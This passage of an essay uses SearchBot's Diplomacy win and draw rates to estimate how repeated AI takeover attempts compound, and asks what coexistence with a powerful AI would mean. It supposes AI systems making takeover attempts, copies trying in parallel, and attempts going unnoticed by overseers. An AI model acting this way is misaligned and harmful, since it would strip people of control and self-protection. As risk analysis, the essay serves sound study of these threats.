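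1 − (1 − 0.138)^5 = 52%

The table shows the same calculation for an average and a very strong Diplomacy player, using James's estimates of 4% and 25%.

| Chance per attempt | One success or more in 5 attempts | One success or more in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 13.8% | 52% | 95% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% |

SearchBot's win rate comes from only 116 games, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 21%. That would give it a 36% to 70% chance of winning at least once in five attempts.

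A Diplomacy player who wins a solo victory starts over in the next game, but an AI that gained decisive control might never have to give it up. A low success rate per attempt is therefore only limited reassurance, because people would have to stop every attempt.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, so this estimate could be too high or too low. The 13.8% might reflect our uncertainty about how good the defences are. If there is an even chance that they always hold or that they fail 27.6% of the time, the average is still 13.8%, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts falls to 40%. If they either always hold or always fail, that chance stays at 13.8% however many attempts there are.

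People would also learn from failed attempts. If each failure halved the chance of success on the next attempt, the total chance over five attempts would be about 25%, and further attempts would add almost nothing. A system that people caught and switched off might not get a second attempt.

But the attackers may improve faster than the defenders. If an attempt's chance of success rose by half after each failure, because newer systems were more capable or because the attempts went unnoticed, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 92%. Copies could also make many attempts at once, before anyone had learned from the first. The 52% therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up and is not a forecast.

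A failed attempt by one AI to take control also wouldn't mean that people had won. SearchBot lost nearly half its games, and another player may have soloed in any of those. The equivalent might be a second AI taking control, or a government using an AI to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy.

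### What a draw would mean

SearchBot drew 43 games, or 37%, so the argument also depends on what a draw would correspond to in the real world. The hopeful answer is coexistence, in which the AI keeps some power and people keep enough to protect themselves. A draw in Diplomacy can mean this, but the AI in a draw may be a leader with 17 centres or a minor power with one.

A draw also leaves out eliminated players. If an AI and a few governments settled into a stable balance of power, an observer might call it a draw even though most of the world's people had no say in it.

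The larger problem is that a draw ends the game. Many Diplomacy draws happen because time runs out or the players want to stop, so nobody finds out whether the balance would have lasted. An AI and the people around it would have to continue from the same position the next day. Only a draw along a stalemate line comes close to lasting shared power, and neither side can break through such a line because the map and the strength of the units never change.

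If one side keeps getting stronger, the balance may be temporary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares AI to an invasive species because developers design it to do what people do now, which would put the two in competition for the same role. In some of the games described earlier, the defenders only had to hold their line until the organisers or moderators declared a draw, but people living with a powerful AI would have no such end date. If their arrangement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 64% chance of collapsing within 50 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 5%.
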